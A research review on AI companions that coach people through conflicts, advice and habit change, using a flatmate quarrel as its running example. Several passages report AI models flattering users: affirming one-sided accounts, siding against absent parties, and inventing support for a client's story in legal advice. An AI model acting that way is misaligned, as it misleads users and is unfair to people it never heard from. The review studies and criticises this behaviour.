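A chess engine can show that a move was bad because the game has a winner. Listening has no such clear outcome, but research supports rules such as "don't give unsolicited advice", and people without special training tended to prefer conversations that followed such rules. Some evidence therefore supports a companion that corrects Dana for interrupting a grieving colleague with advice.

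Even listening rules don't suit every situation. The empathy experiment covered support for strangers and colleagues in the US, and its researchers note that spouses and close friends may comfort each other differently. Lin and colleagues warn that what seems confident in one culture may seem aggressive in another. The graduate students using CARE complained that it kept assessing basic listening skills while they were trying more advanced techniques. When a test in *FaciliTrain* accepted only one technique as correct, a tester objected that "there is no single right way to facilitate", and the developers changed the test to allow several.

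A rule for how to live is much harder to defend. Suppose the companion tells Dana that friendship matters more than clean pans, so she was wrong to threaten to move out. No panel of raters could settle whether she was wrong, because what most people prefer might not be right for her. A counselling exercise gives the trainee a role with a purpose, but Dana has to decide for herself whether she wants a cleaner kitchen, a closer friendship or a different flat.

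One solution is to make the correction depend on Dana's goal: "If you want him to agree to a rule, you haven't proposed one in this reply." She can then answer that she wanted something else. *IMBUE* works roughly this way. Lin and colleagues chose participants who could state their goals clearly, and the system does not help people set goals.

The definition of success still depends on values. *IMBUE* follows its clinical experts in not counting a negotiation as successful if the person gets what they want but becomes agitated. Someone who badly needs a raise might disagree. But a companion that accepted every goal and corrected only the person's method would help Dana frighten Jonas if that was what she wanted.

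None of these experiments tested correcting people's goals. The chess result suggests that doing so widely risks leading many people to make the same choices. Chess players who adopt the same openings may at least be winning more games, but if thousands of people received the same advice about when to leave a flatmate, their agreement would not be evidence that they had chosen well.

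## Perspective-taking prompts

A companion that can't determine what Dana should want can still prompt her to take Jonas's perspective by considering how the situation looks to him. People seldom do this on their own. Tarvirdians and colleagues found that it was rare when they scored people's reflections on big decisions.

Perspective-taking is easy to confuse with sympathy, agreement or insight into what the other person really thinks.

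| What Dana does | What it might sound like |
| --- | --- |
| Takes Jonas's perspective | "He gets home at midnight, and the first thing he hears from me is a complaint." |
| Sympathises with him | "Poor Jonas, he must be exhausted." |
| Agrees with him | "He's right, the pans can wait until morning." |
| Guesses correctly | "I thought he felt nagged, and he says he did." |

Dana can do any of these without the others. She can see why Jonas feels nagged and still think he should wash his pans. Knowing how things look to him would also help her if she wanted to hurt him.

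Of the goals of perspective-taking, guessing correctly is the hardest to achieve by thinking alone. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective helps them predict that person's thoughts and feelings. The instruction didn't help. If anything, it made people less accurate and more confident, according to a passage from the study quoted in the science magazine Nautilus. A prompt to take Jonas's perspective could therefore make Dana more confident in a wrong idea about him.

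### Asking for the other view or supplying it

A companion can ask Dana to imagine Jonas's perspective ("How do you think this week has looked to Jonas?") or describe it to her ("Jonas is worn out from late shifts and thinks you only talk to him to complain"). She might answer the question without much thought ("He thinks he can get away with it"). The description at least gives her something new to consider, but it helps her understand Jonas only if it is true. It can be true in the practice simulation, because the designers invented Jonas and can tell the companion about his shifts. With a real flatmate, the companion knows only what Dana has said.

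Giving people a perspective to take can still have a strong effect. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 554 people in the UK to different AI conversations. One was a role-play that put them into a first-person story, another asked them to imagine refugees' experiences, and a neutral one covered everyday topics. On a 100-point scale, support for helping refugees rose 9.7 points more with the role-play than with the neutral chat, and 3.6 points more with the imagining exercise. Neither the role-play nor the imagining exercise reliably changed general opinions of refugees.

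The role-play also raised support in Kenya, by 12.6 points, but a separate UK study with a two-week follow-up found a weaker effect that could be due to chance. These studies did not test coaching, since the AI did not comment on anything people had done. A role-play also differs from an imagining exercise in other ways besides who supplies the perspective.

### Restating a complaint: PerspectiveCoach

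The companion has less to guess if it can read the other person's own words. Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2026), in *PerspectiveCoach*, built a chatbot of this kind for software developers. The developer pastes in a complaint from a user and then describes that user's experience over five rounds. The chatbot runs on GPT-4 with instructions to comment on each attempt in these ways:

- If the wording is close to the original, it asks the developer to rephrase.
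- If the developer has added blame or a moral judgment that the complaint doesn't contain, it points this out.
- If the developer is struggling, it suggests ways to put the concern, and offers less help as they improve.

Suppose Jonas has texted Dana, "I get in at midnight and there's already a message about the pans." If she restates this as "He's annoyed that I caught him", the coach should object that Jonas didn't say that. "He comes home late and finds a complaint waiting" would be fine.

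Eighteen developers from four English-speaking countries tried the coach with a real post about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid, then rated five statements about the coach's usefulness. The average ratings ranged from 4.58 to 4.74 out of 5, with the highest for helping them consider other perspectives. But no comparison group did the exercise without the coach, and the researchers warn that participants may have given the answers they thought would get their work approved and paid.

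Olson and colleagues also measured how close each restatement came to the original post. On the measure that compares meaning, the best attempts were on average 6.4 percent closer than the first ones. This gain is weak evidence of learning, because the best of several attempts will usually be better than the first even if quality varies at random. By the last attempt, the group's average similarity was 10.8 percent lower than at the start, although the average change within individuals was close to zero (−0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1).

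The researchers explain that once a restatement was good enough, the conversation moved on to the developer's own role. One developer wondered how many "neutral" design choices "actively enable this". If that explanation is right, the lower similarity may be a good sign, since the developers had stopped paraphrasing the complaint and started examining their own work.

For comparison, four pairs from the researchers' own academic community told each other about bad experiences with software and restated what they had heard. Their first restatements were closer in meaning to the original (0.59, against 0.55 with the chatbot). However, the events were different and the partners could talk to each other, so the gap doesn't show that people coach better than the AI.

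One clear advantage of the pairs was that the person being described could object. Four of the eight asked for changes, in one case to a restatement that had scored above the median on all four similarity measures. The person who wrote the Eid post was never shown the developers' restatements.

### Advising a character

A companion can also show people their own behaviour in someone else. *Walk in Their Shoes to Navigate Your Own Path* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProcrastiMate, a text adventure about procrastination. An early version told players that they were procrastinating, and some felt judged or stuck to the methods they already used. In the final version, the player instead counsels students at a fictional university.

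The player reads a student's story about procrastinating and picks a strategy card, such as breaking a large task into smaller steps. The procrastination in each story has one of four causes: low confidence, a task that seems worthless, distractions or a distant deadline. If the card doesn't fit the cause, the student explains why it wouldn't help, in dialogue written by GPT-4. Stories in the last level have two causes each and draw on what the player told the researchers about their own procrastination.

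Twenty-seven university students played over two weeks, and 22 of them said that advising characters had made them more open-minded about possible strategies. "It is easier to see clearly why others procrastinate," one said. Another saw detailed plans fail for a character and realised that her own planning might be a way to avoid the work. A third used to accuse slow teammates of being irresponsible, but now thought that they might dislike their task or find it too hard. Of these three changes, the last is closest to what a prompt about Jonas would aim for.

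Negative feelings about procrastination fell from 3.19 to 2.79 out of 5. Without a comparison group, the study can't show that the game caused this, and players could feel less guilty without procrastinating less. Two players worried that understanding the causes would give them an excuse. Several said they had used the strategies in daily life, but nobody checked this. The questionnaire also measured understanding of the characters (4.43 out of 5) separately from sharing their feelings (4.22), but only once, after the game.

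A companion could use the same method with Dana. It might describe someone who puts up with a mess for weeks and then loses their temper, and ask what advice she would give.

### Consequences that arrive later

*Prompting Destiny* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a role-playing game in which the player raises a young prince. Over four seasons, the player guides him through moral dilemmas by choosing options or typing advice. GPT-4 writes the story and the prince's reactions. Another model evaluates the player's decisions, but the player sees no scores. The consequences appear later in the story, for example as unrest in the kingdom or a loss of trust, and the game ends with a summary of the prince's growth.

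The designers hid the scores so that players would attend to the prince instead of trying to win points, and some of the 12 players described doing so. One said, "I began to worry about the prince's feelings, not how to win." Another said, "the way I educate him is no different from his father". Players also described sudden realisations between seasons about choices they had overlooked. The delay may have helped, since players who saw a score after every sentence would have judged the sentence by its score before seeing its effect.

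Yang and colleagues make no causal claims, because every player's game had the hidden scores and delayed consequences. The interviews may also have prompted some of the reflection. Researchers opened the discussion with the summary and asked whether any events had made players "question the controllability of education", and one of the main themes they report is that education felt uncontrollable.

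Most of the evidence on each game comes from what players told researchers. Neither study tested whether players understood a real person any better.

### Does affirmation push the other person out of view?

As the section on praise described, people who discussed a quarrel with an affirming AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI disapproved. To look for a reason, Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to label whether each AI message mentioned the other person and whether it considered their point of view. Two experts checked a sample of the labels. The affirming AI mentioned the other person less often than the disapproving AI did. It also considered their view much less often, in fewer than 10 percent of its messages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that affirmation may reduce repair by keeping people focused on themselves.

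Ibrahim and colleagues tested the effect on users directly in a study of 1,099 people. Compared with the neutral AI, the affirming one did not reduce perspective-taking or increase blame. In the team's three-week study, however, the affirming AI's advice was more self-focused than the neutral AI's. Together, these results suggest that an AI can leave Jonas out of its advice without making Dana less likely to consider his perspective.

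The studies' different comparisons may explain this disagreement too. A disapproving AI can hardly tell Dana she was unfair without saying something about Jonas, so it may have raised perspective-taking above its usual level, while the affirming AI left it unchanged. The neutral AI in the other study didn't have to argue the other person's case, so a comparison with it would miss any effect of hearing that case.

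Another, simpler explanation for the difference in repair is that people may be readier to apologise because an AI has told them they were wrong, whether or not they have thought about the other person. Cheng and colleagues' analysis can't rule this out because it counted perspectives only in the AI's messages and didn't measure users' thoughts.

An experiment could settle the matter by varying the verdict and the other person's view separately.

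| Verdict | Without Jonas's view | With Jonas's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirming | "It was fair to refuse. The kitchen is yours too." | "It was fair to refuse. Jonas may have felt ambushed." |
| Neutral | "You refused to wash the pans. The kitchen is shared." | "You refused to wash the pans. Jonas may have felt ambushed." |
| Disapproving | "Refusing was unfair. The kitchen is shared." | "Refusing was unfair. Jonas may have felt ambushed." |

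Researchers would randomly assign people to discuss a quarrel of their own with one of the versions. Before and after the chat, participants would describe the quarrel from the other person's side and say how willing they were to make amends. If Cheng and colleagues' explanation is right, the versions that include the other person's view should make people more willing to make amends, even when the AI affirms the user. If the AI's verdict matters instead, adding that view should make little difference. A group that wrote both descriptions without an AI would show whether affirmation lowers perspective-taking or disapproval raises it.

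### Hearing only one side

The main objection to these prompts is that the companion has never heard from Jonas, so it may be making up what it tells Dana he thinks. An invented view can be unfair to him ("He doesn't respect you") or too generous ("He's overwhelmed"). A generous view can also do harm, because if Jonas leaves the pans out to annoy her, the companion would be teaching her to excuse it.

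Yuan, Han and colleagues found in *What Did They Mean?* (2026) that AI models readily fill in the gaps when someone's behavior is ambiguous. They wrote 24 questions about ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason, and put them to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini in March 2025. Only 9 of the 72 replies kept the uncertainty open. In one question, a woman had laughed all evening but said goodbye without mentioning another meeting. Gemini replied that there was "a strong possibility she's interested in seeing you again".

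Models also responded differently to first-person accounts, which are nearly always what a companion receives, than to third-person accounts. They built on the suggested interpretation in 36 percent of replies to first-person accounts and 19 percent of replies to third-person accounts. They replaced it with a different but equally definite one in 8 percent and 17 percent, respectively.

The count of nine may overstate how badly the models did. One researcher did the coding, and a reply failed if its advice assumed any particular reading of the situation. By that standard, Gemini failed for suggesting "a direct, but gentle, conversation" with a friend who hadn't repaid a debt, although talking to the friend is the obvious way to find out why. Only 40 percent of replies settled on a single account of what had happened or what someone meant. The study also involved no users, so it doesn't show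 that anyone believed the replies.

Real conversations show a similar problem. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in 2026 that Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back and 9 percent of those where they didn't. The company thinks that pushback combined with a one-sided story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral, and it has used such patterns to design new training. Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong based only on the user's account, according to a passage from the study quoted in Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude*.

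In most quarrels nobody can check what the AI has added, but in legal disputes it can be checked against a court record, which covers more than the client's side. *DLawBench* (2026) compared AI legal consultations with such records and found that models could adopt the client's version of events or invent support for it. Some of this advice would have seemed helpful to anyone who had heard only from the client.

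Designers can test a companion for one-sidedness by switching which side of a conflict the user is on. Earlier research summarised in *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models may affirm both sides of the same conflict depending on who asks. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures this with 1,591 pairs of accounts, counting how often a model tells both people that they were not at fault. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) isolates the cause more precisely with a test that includes both sides of 60 disputes and changes only their order and which side belongs to the user. A designer could use a similar test to check whether a companion would explain Jonas's view as generously to Dana as it would if Jonas were asking.

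Even an impartial companion would not know what Jonas thinks. Asking Dana to imagine his view avoids speaking for him, but she may also guess wrong. The companion could instead help her find out by saying, "You think he's ignoring you. What could you ask him that would tell you if that's true?" This is in line with Eyal and colleagues' advice to ask people for their perspective rather than imagine it.

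## Effects on decisions in daily life

Suppose Dana ends a practice session intending to ask Jonas for a rule about the pans. The session's effect depends on several further steps, and most studies measure only one or two of them.

| Step | In Dana's case | How a study could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intention | She means to ask him this week | A question straight after the session |
| Reported action | She says later that she asked him | A follow-up survey |
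| Observed action | She did ask him | Message records, a sensor or a witness |
| Benefit | Life in the flat gets better | Measures of well-being or of the relationship, compared with people who had no companion |

Evidence of an effect on one step does not show an effect on the next. Dana, for example, might lose her nerve, or later remember a muttered remark as a proper conversation. She might also ask him clearly and start a worse quarrel. The small customer-service trial by Shidara and colleagues found an early advantage in motivation but no later advantage in self-rated behaviour.

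### Twenty minutes of advice

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, provides much of the evidence on reported action. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, recruited 2,302 adults who were broadly representative of the UK population. The trial had four stages:

1. People filled in well-being questionnaires, chose health, careers or relationships as a topic, and answered 16 questions about it.
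2. Chance assigned them to one of nine versions of a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o.
3. Straight afterwards, they repeated the questionnaires and rated how far they intended to follow the advice.
4. Two to three weeks later, about 95 percent of them returned and reported whether they had followed it.

In eight of the nine versions, people discussed a personal problem. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the AI was told to give specific, actionable advice, whether it had extra safety instructions, and whether it could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. In the control condition, people discussed a hobby or interest.

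Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent of those who had chatted about hobbies.

difference = 75.6 − 59.5 = 16.1 percentage points

relative increase = 16.1 / 59.5 = 27 percent

The 95 percent interval runs from 10 to 22 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the hobby group's figure was almost four fifths of the headline figure. That group's chatbot had no instructions to give advice and still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange. Someone who had talked about board games could try a new game and truthfully report having followed advice.

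The 16 points therefore don't measure what share of people acted because of the AI. A man who told GPT-4o that he slept badly may already have planned to drink less coffee, and if he did, he would count as following its advice. Comparison with the hobby group can't correct for this, because that group received different advice, some of it probably more fun to follow. To measure the AI's effect, researchers would need to track what people with the same problems did without advice.

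Nobody checked whether participants had followed the advice. Those who had stated a stronger intention to follow it were more likely to say later that they had. They may have acted on their intentions, or they may have wanted to seem consistent or to please the researchers. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer that looked best.

### Which advice people followed

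People were slightly more likely to report following the AI's advice when it had their personal details (77.7 percent) than when it did not (73.6 percent). The interval for this difference runs from 0.2 to 8 percentage points. The AI gave no more advice with the details than without them, so the researchers suggest that its advice was more suitable. A companion that remembers months of conversations would have far more personal information, but the trial did not test one. Instructing the AI to make its advice actionable did not reliably increase how often people reported following it.

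People also reported following serious advice about as often as trivial advice. An AI grader rated the main suggestion in each chat by how much was at stake, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take. More than 60 percent of people given advice in the higher categories said they followed it. People were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, but the uncertainty interval included no change. Since the researchers did not assign the stakes at random, people who received drastic advice may already have been considering a drastic step.

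Whether following advice often amounts to over-reliance depends on how good the advice is. Here, a filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful before the person saw it, and a later review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09 percent of the AI's messages.

The rate varied somewhat by topic, at 73.0 percent for health, 70.5 percent for relationships and 64.8 percent for careers. Only the difference between health and careers was reliable. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6 percent, so the overall and topic calculations must have counted different sets of people. The three topic rates can still be compared with one another.

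### Did the advice help?

Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby (β = −0.09 on a combined well-being score). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, so any lasting advantage of personal advice over a hobby chat would be very small. The personalised versions did slightly better than the others at follow-up, but no better than the hobby chat.

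People who followed the advice felt better two to three weeks later than people who did not. The same was true in the hobby group, where the gap was if anything larger (0.17, against 0.11). Acting on any suggestion may help people, or those who were ready to change something may have been about to feel better anyway. Symptoms of depression or anxiety worsened in about 6 to 8 percent of people, at similar rates in every version.

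Because everyone in the trial had a chat, it can't show whether both kinds of chat helped equally or neither helped. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) compares people with and without AI assistants. The researchers found users willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week and randomly assigned some of them to do so. Those who gave them up became less lonely and socialized more. The experiment covers all uses of AI assistants, so it doesn't show that coaching makes people lonely, but it is a reason not to assume that conversations with an AI are harmless.

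### Observed action

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memory by giving them something real to do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and submitted their name and email address. The study included two experiments with a total of 14,779 people. Compared with people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, those in the persuasive chats were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

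A conversation of about seven minutes can change what people do, at least when the action takes little effort and can be done at once. More surprisingly, the versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. With so few versions and strategies, a moderate link is still possible in either experiment. A direct comparison in the first experiment gives firmer evidence. Instructions to supply information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other instructions, but signing rose by about the same amount with both (12 and 13 points).

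In the second experiment, information was the least effective strategy for getting signatures (16.2 points). Helping people plan when and how they would act worked somewhat better (21.2 points), and a mixture of all the strategies worked best (23.7 points). The chats changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who already had. By analogy, a companion might leave Dana's opinion of Jonas unchanged but still get her to send a message she had been putting off.

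AI can change both attitudes and behaviour. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI outperformed professional fundraisers at changing attitudes and, in a separate experiment, at getting people to give real money to charity. But if a study ranks two versions of a companion by what people say they believe, the ranking may not hold for what they do. These experiments also gave the AI a goal of its own, whereas a coaching companion is supposed to serve the user's goals.

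### Four weeks with Beebo

Coaching usually aims to build habits, which takes longer than making a single decision. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested an exercise app for four weeks with 54 people who were not very active. Everyone had weekly plans, reminders and a picture of a garden that grew as they completed their plans. Twenty-six of them, chosen at random, also had Beebo, a language-model coach that helped make the plans, commented on progress and suggested alternatives when something got in the way. The other 28 used menus and standard messages.

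| Change over the study | With Beebo | Without Beebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reported activity, in MET-minutes a week | +334 | +346 |
| Share reaching 150 minutes of exercise a week, from watch data | 31% to 74% | 41% to 71% |
| Belief that one's activity is good for one's health (five-point scale) | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Enjoyment of exercise (five-point scale) | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Confidence in being able to exercise (five-point scale) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

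MET-minutes are minutes of activity multiplied by its intensity, so 334 MET-minutes equal roughly 100 minutes of walking. Activity rose by almost the same amount in both groups. Neither increase proves that the app worked, because participants had volunteered to become more active, received at least $126 and knew that researchers could see their data.

The watches gave no clearer sign of a benefit from Beebo. Jörke and colleagues report that daily steps rose by 994 with Beebo and by 1,648 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers' model estimates a starting difference of −692 steps a day and a weekly trend of +229 in Beebo's favour. If the weeks run from 1 to 4, as the published formula indicates, the average week is 2.5:

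average difference = −692 + (229 × 2.5) ≈ −120 steps a day

That is almost no difference, which matches what people reported. The trend might mean that Beebo's users kept up their activity better, but it was not reliable either.

Jörke and colleagues put more weight on the change in beliefs, and conclude that language models may be better at shifting the mindsets that precede lasting change. They did not test whether that difference was statistically significant. A rough calculation from their published averages and standard deviations gives the 0.44-point gap a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 0.9 (d ≈ 0.5), which is borderline even for a single planned test. This was one of about 40 survey measures, so a few gaps of that size could appear by chance. Beebo's users also began 0.20 points lower and ended 0.24 points higher, so nearly half of the gap came from their lower start. This trial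 does not establish the shift in mindset, but it is a reasonable idea to test in a larger one.

The interviews help explain why activity did not differ between the groups. Both groups had the plans, reminders and garden, and people in both mostly credited these with keeping them going. Beebo's users valued its help in rescheduling a missed walk or finding somewhere to exercise in the rain, and several described becoming kinder to themselves about bad days. One complained that the AI "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by offering to reduce the plan, though the same offer would be good coaching for someone who had skipped a walk because of a sore foot.

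### Students and diets

The six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students, had more favourable results. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to use the app at least twice a week or to wait for it. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel, talks with them and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. By the end, the app's users reported more positive feelings than the waiting group (d = 0.33). Their loneliness fell faster, and they reported gains in belonging and resilience. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not detectably change.

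Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The others, who ran recruitment and data collection, declared no conflicts, and the team registered the trial in advance. The design is a bigger concern than the funding, because students knew whether they had received an app meant to make them feel better or been put in the waiting group. The main results are also statistically fragile. For the measures that improved, the p-values for the difference in change over time lie between about .02 and .05, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for testing so many outcomes.

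The fall in loneliness among Flourish users doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks of an affirming AI. That study compared two AIs, and Flourish also encourages its users to talk to other people. Cachia and colleagues think those activities contributed to the fall, although the comparison between groups can't separate their effect from the chatbot's.

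A language model added little to diet coaching in a seven-week trial. Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Can't Help*, gave all 81 participants a chatbot that summarised their food diaries. The chatbot used fixed templates for one group, a language model reworded the messages for a second, and a model also offered counselling about problems such as eating under stress for a third. In a separate test before the trial, people had preferred about 65 percent of the reworded messages to the originals.

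Despite the preference for the wording, diets did not clearly differ between groups. Of 18 comparisons on calories and nutrients, one was statistically significant, about what chance would produce. Positive and negative emotions did not reliably differ either. The group with counselling used the chatbot on more days than the group with templates, but it also got a reminder from the chatbot every Friday that counselling was available.

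The system was weak by current standards, and a better companion might have done more. It used Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, and its counselling feature could not see the food diaries, so it couldn't tell someone who struggled with snacks what she had eaten that week. Even so, the trial shows that little can be inferred from people liking a message.

### Behaviour that depends on other people

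Mehjabin, Kautz and Nepal (2026), in *Not All Nudges Land*, used students' journals to look for a link between intention and action. Twenty students had used an app that wrote journaling prompts from their phone data, about topics such as exercise or time with friends. The researchers compared phone data from the three days before each of 369 entries with the three days after. Incoming text messages increased after 62.9 percent of the relevant entries and walking after 58.0 percent. Conversations at places to eat increased after only 22 percent, and visits to fraternity and sorority houses after 15 percent.

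Mehjabin and colleagues conclude that journaling prompts rarely change behaviour that depends on other people. If so, prompts are unlikely to help Dana, whose plan needs Jonas to be at home and willing to talk. The conclusion is plausible, since a person can go for a walk without anyone's agreement, but cycling (12.5 percent) and gym visits (20.0 percent) had equally poor results, and people can do those alone.

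The scoring may explain part of the pattern, because an entry counted as a success only if the behaviour increased or, for phone use, decreased. A student who had no lunch with friends in either period would count as a failure, as would one who never cycled. Rare activities would therefore score low whether or not they involved other people. The study also had no comparison days without journaling. Behaviour that merely varies from day to day will rise about half the time, and the overall success rate was 45.8 percent, so the figures do not show that the journal changed behaviour.

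When a prompt invited students to set a goal, about half of their answers stated an intention, compared with 9.3 percent after open-ended prompts. But only 27 of the 71 entries with an intention (38 percent) preceded an improvement, which was no higher than the rate for entries in general. The exception was incoming texts, which increased after all eight entries that stated an intention, though eight entries are too few to support a conclusion. Statements of intention that were followed by change tended to be longer, with a median of 45 words compared with 25.5 for the rest. Writing more may have helped students act, or the students who cared most about a goal may have had more to say about it.

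### Why some trials find gains

The trials differ in almost every respect, so no single explanation can account for all of the results. Comparing them still shows which explanations fit poorly.

| Trial | People and period | Compared with | Outcome | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302, one chat | A chat about hobbies | Reported advice-following | +16 points |
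| Luettgau and colleagues | The same | The same | Well-being after 2–3 weeks | None detected |
| Schimpf and colleagues | 323 analysed, two weeks | No support | Reported progress on goals | d = 0.33 |
| Schimpf and colleagues | The same | A written questionnaire | Reported progress on goals | d = 0.08, not reliable |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486, six weeks | A waiting list | Reported well-being | Small gains on several measures |
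| Jörke and colleagues | 54, four weeks | The same app without a language model | Activity, reported and measured | None reliable |
| Li and colleagues | 81, seven weeks | A chatbot with fixed templates | Diet, from food diaries | No consistent gain |

The choice of comparison group seems to best explain the pattern of results. Companions tend to look helpful when compared with no intervention, but much less so when compared with a plan, a form or a simpler program. The career-coaching trial by Schimpf and colleagues is the most informative here because it made both comparisons with the same measure. Much of the benefit may come from setting goals and thinking them over, whether or not an AI comments.

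One small study goes against this pattern. In *Exploring Personalized Health Support through Data-Driven, Theory-Guided LLMs*, Wang, Griffith and colleagues (2025) had 16 people use a sleep coach and a simpler chatbot during an eight-week study. They report longer sleep and better activity scores with the coach. They used data from wearable devices, so the result does not depend on participants' memory. However, the coach had a separate algorithm that chose activities based on the weather, the time of day and how well the person had slept after similar activities. Better recommendations could explain the gain even if the conversation added nothing.

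Using a companion more does not necessarily change behavior more. Beebo's users spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group but were no more active. When few people use a tool, the average effect can understate the effect on those who do. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), only 17 percent of the patients given access to a chatbot used it, and the estimated effects on those users were about five times as large as the average across everyone offered it. Some of these effects were unwelcome, since patients with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow medical advice.

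Self-report alone does not explain the pattern either. Neither people's own accounts of their exercise nor data from their watches showed an advantage for Beebo. Self-report may mislead most when one group has an app and the other has nothing, because only the group with the app has a reason to expect an improvement. If both groups have something that looks useful, their expectations are closer.

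The effect may also depend on the kind of outcome, since beliefs and moods can shift within a conversation but a diet has to change at every meal. This remains a guess, because the trials with favourable results on mood or belief are also the ones with weak comparisons or fragile statistics.

Several of the null results come from trials too small to detect a modest benefit. Jörke and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 352 people to detect a difference of d = 0.3 between groups, but they had 54. The comparison between the career coach and the questionnaire had about 110 people in each group, and even its result is compatible with an advantage of up to roughly d = 0.35.

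In a trial on quarrels like Dana's, researchers could also ask the other person a few weeks later whether the conversation took place and whether anything improved. Jonas would know if Dana had asked him for a rule about the pans, and he might disagree with her about whether it helped.

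## When the companion's framing steers the user

Dana rehearses the conversation about the pans once more. Before she replies to the simulated Jonas, the companion could make either of these comments, both of them true:

- "You've washed his pans three times this week, and he hasn't washed yours once."
- "You two have got on well for a year, and he's worked late every night this week."

After the first comment, Dana might write, "From now on, we each wash our own." After the second, she might write, "Could you do the pans when you get up tomorrow?" The first comment is about fairness and the second is about keeping the peace. Neither is false or tells her what to do. They differ in framing, which is the choice of facts, values and words used to present a situation. A companion that nearly always chose the second kind of comment might gradually make Dana more accommodating, and she could find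 nothing to object to in any of its messages.

A comment can change her reply in at least three ways, and researchers need different tests to detect them.

| How the comment works | Example | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana weighs a reason | "He can't agree to a rule you haven't proposed." | The effect disappears when the comment leaves out the reason |
| Dana defers to the companion | "I'd propose a rule." | The effect remains without any reason |
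| The framing works unnoticed | "You've washed his pans three times this week." | The effect shrinks when she also hears what the comment left out |

In practice, these overlap. Having washed the pans three times is a good reason to complain, so a fairness framing works partly by giving Dana a reason. She may not notice that the companion chose this reason from several.

### Weighing reasons or deferring

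Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tried to separate reasons from deference. In their largest experiment, 663 people in the UK judged an everyday dilemma before and after receiving advice. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then finds that it could fetch $300 online. Participants first tried out an AI adviser on other problems. It then recommended the selfish option, and chance decided how it justified this:

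- with sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for
- with no reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma
- with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200

On a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, people moved about 7 points towards the selfish option after a recommendation without reasons, and about 7 points towards the altruistic option when the reasons were absurd. Sensible reasons were not reliably more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and defer to it if nothing looks wrong.

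Reasons may have had a small effect that the experiment could not confirm, since the published averages imply that people moved about 10 points when given sensible reasons. The restatement of the laptop dilemma also ended with the $300 offer, which reminded people of the main argument for breaking the promise, so some of the apparent deference may have been an effect of framing.

A companion that has given people bad advice may still influence their later decisions. In another experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people first used either a helpful adviser or a useless one. The useless one suggested daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three kinds of potted plant when asked about teammates who weren't doing their share. People rated it far lower than the helpful adviser, but when it later gave ordinary advice on a dilemma, it was not reliably less persuasive.

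It's often sensible to defer to experts, as most people do when they believe physicists about exotic states of matter without checking. But philosophers cited by Landes and colleagues give several reasons to treat moral questions differently. They argue that people who defer on moral questions don't learn to judge the next case for themselves, add nothing of their own to their community's moral discussions, and act on a view that isn't authentically theirs. If Dana apologised only because the companion told her to, she would have no answer when Jonas asked what she was sorry for.

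Landes and colleagues also object that a language model generates its advice from statistical patterns, without any commitment to the truth. This argument is less convincing, since a system can be reliable without that commitment, as a calculator is. Other ethicists think a morally superior adviser would deserve deference because good outcomes matter more than how people reach them. They would need a way to show that the adviser is superior, which is hard to do for a quarrel between flatmates.

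### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

People often say they distrust AI on moral questions, but their distrust seems to have little effect on whether they follow its advice. In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) compared AI and human advice in four studies. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly students, chose between two actions in each of nine dilemmas. One group received advice attributed to ChatGPT, a second received advice attributed to a moral expert, and a third received none. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, while advice to seek the best overall outcome had little effect. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or the expert made no reliable difference.

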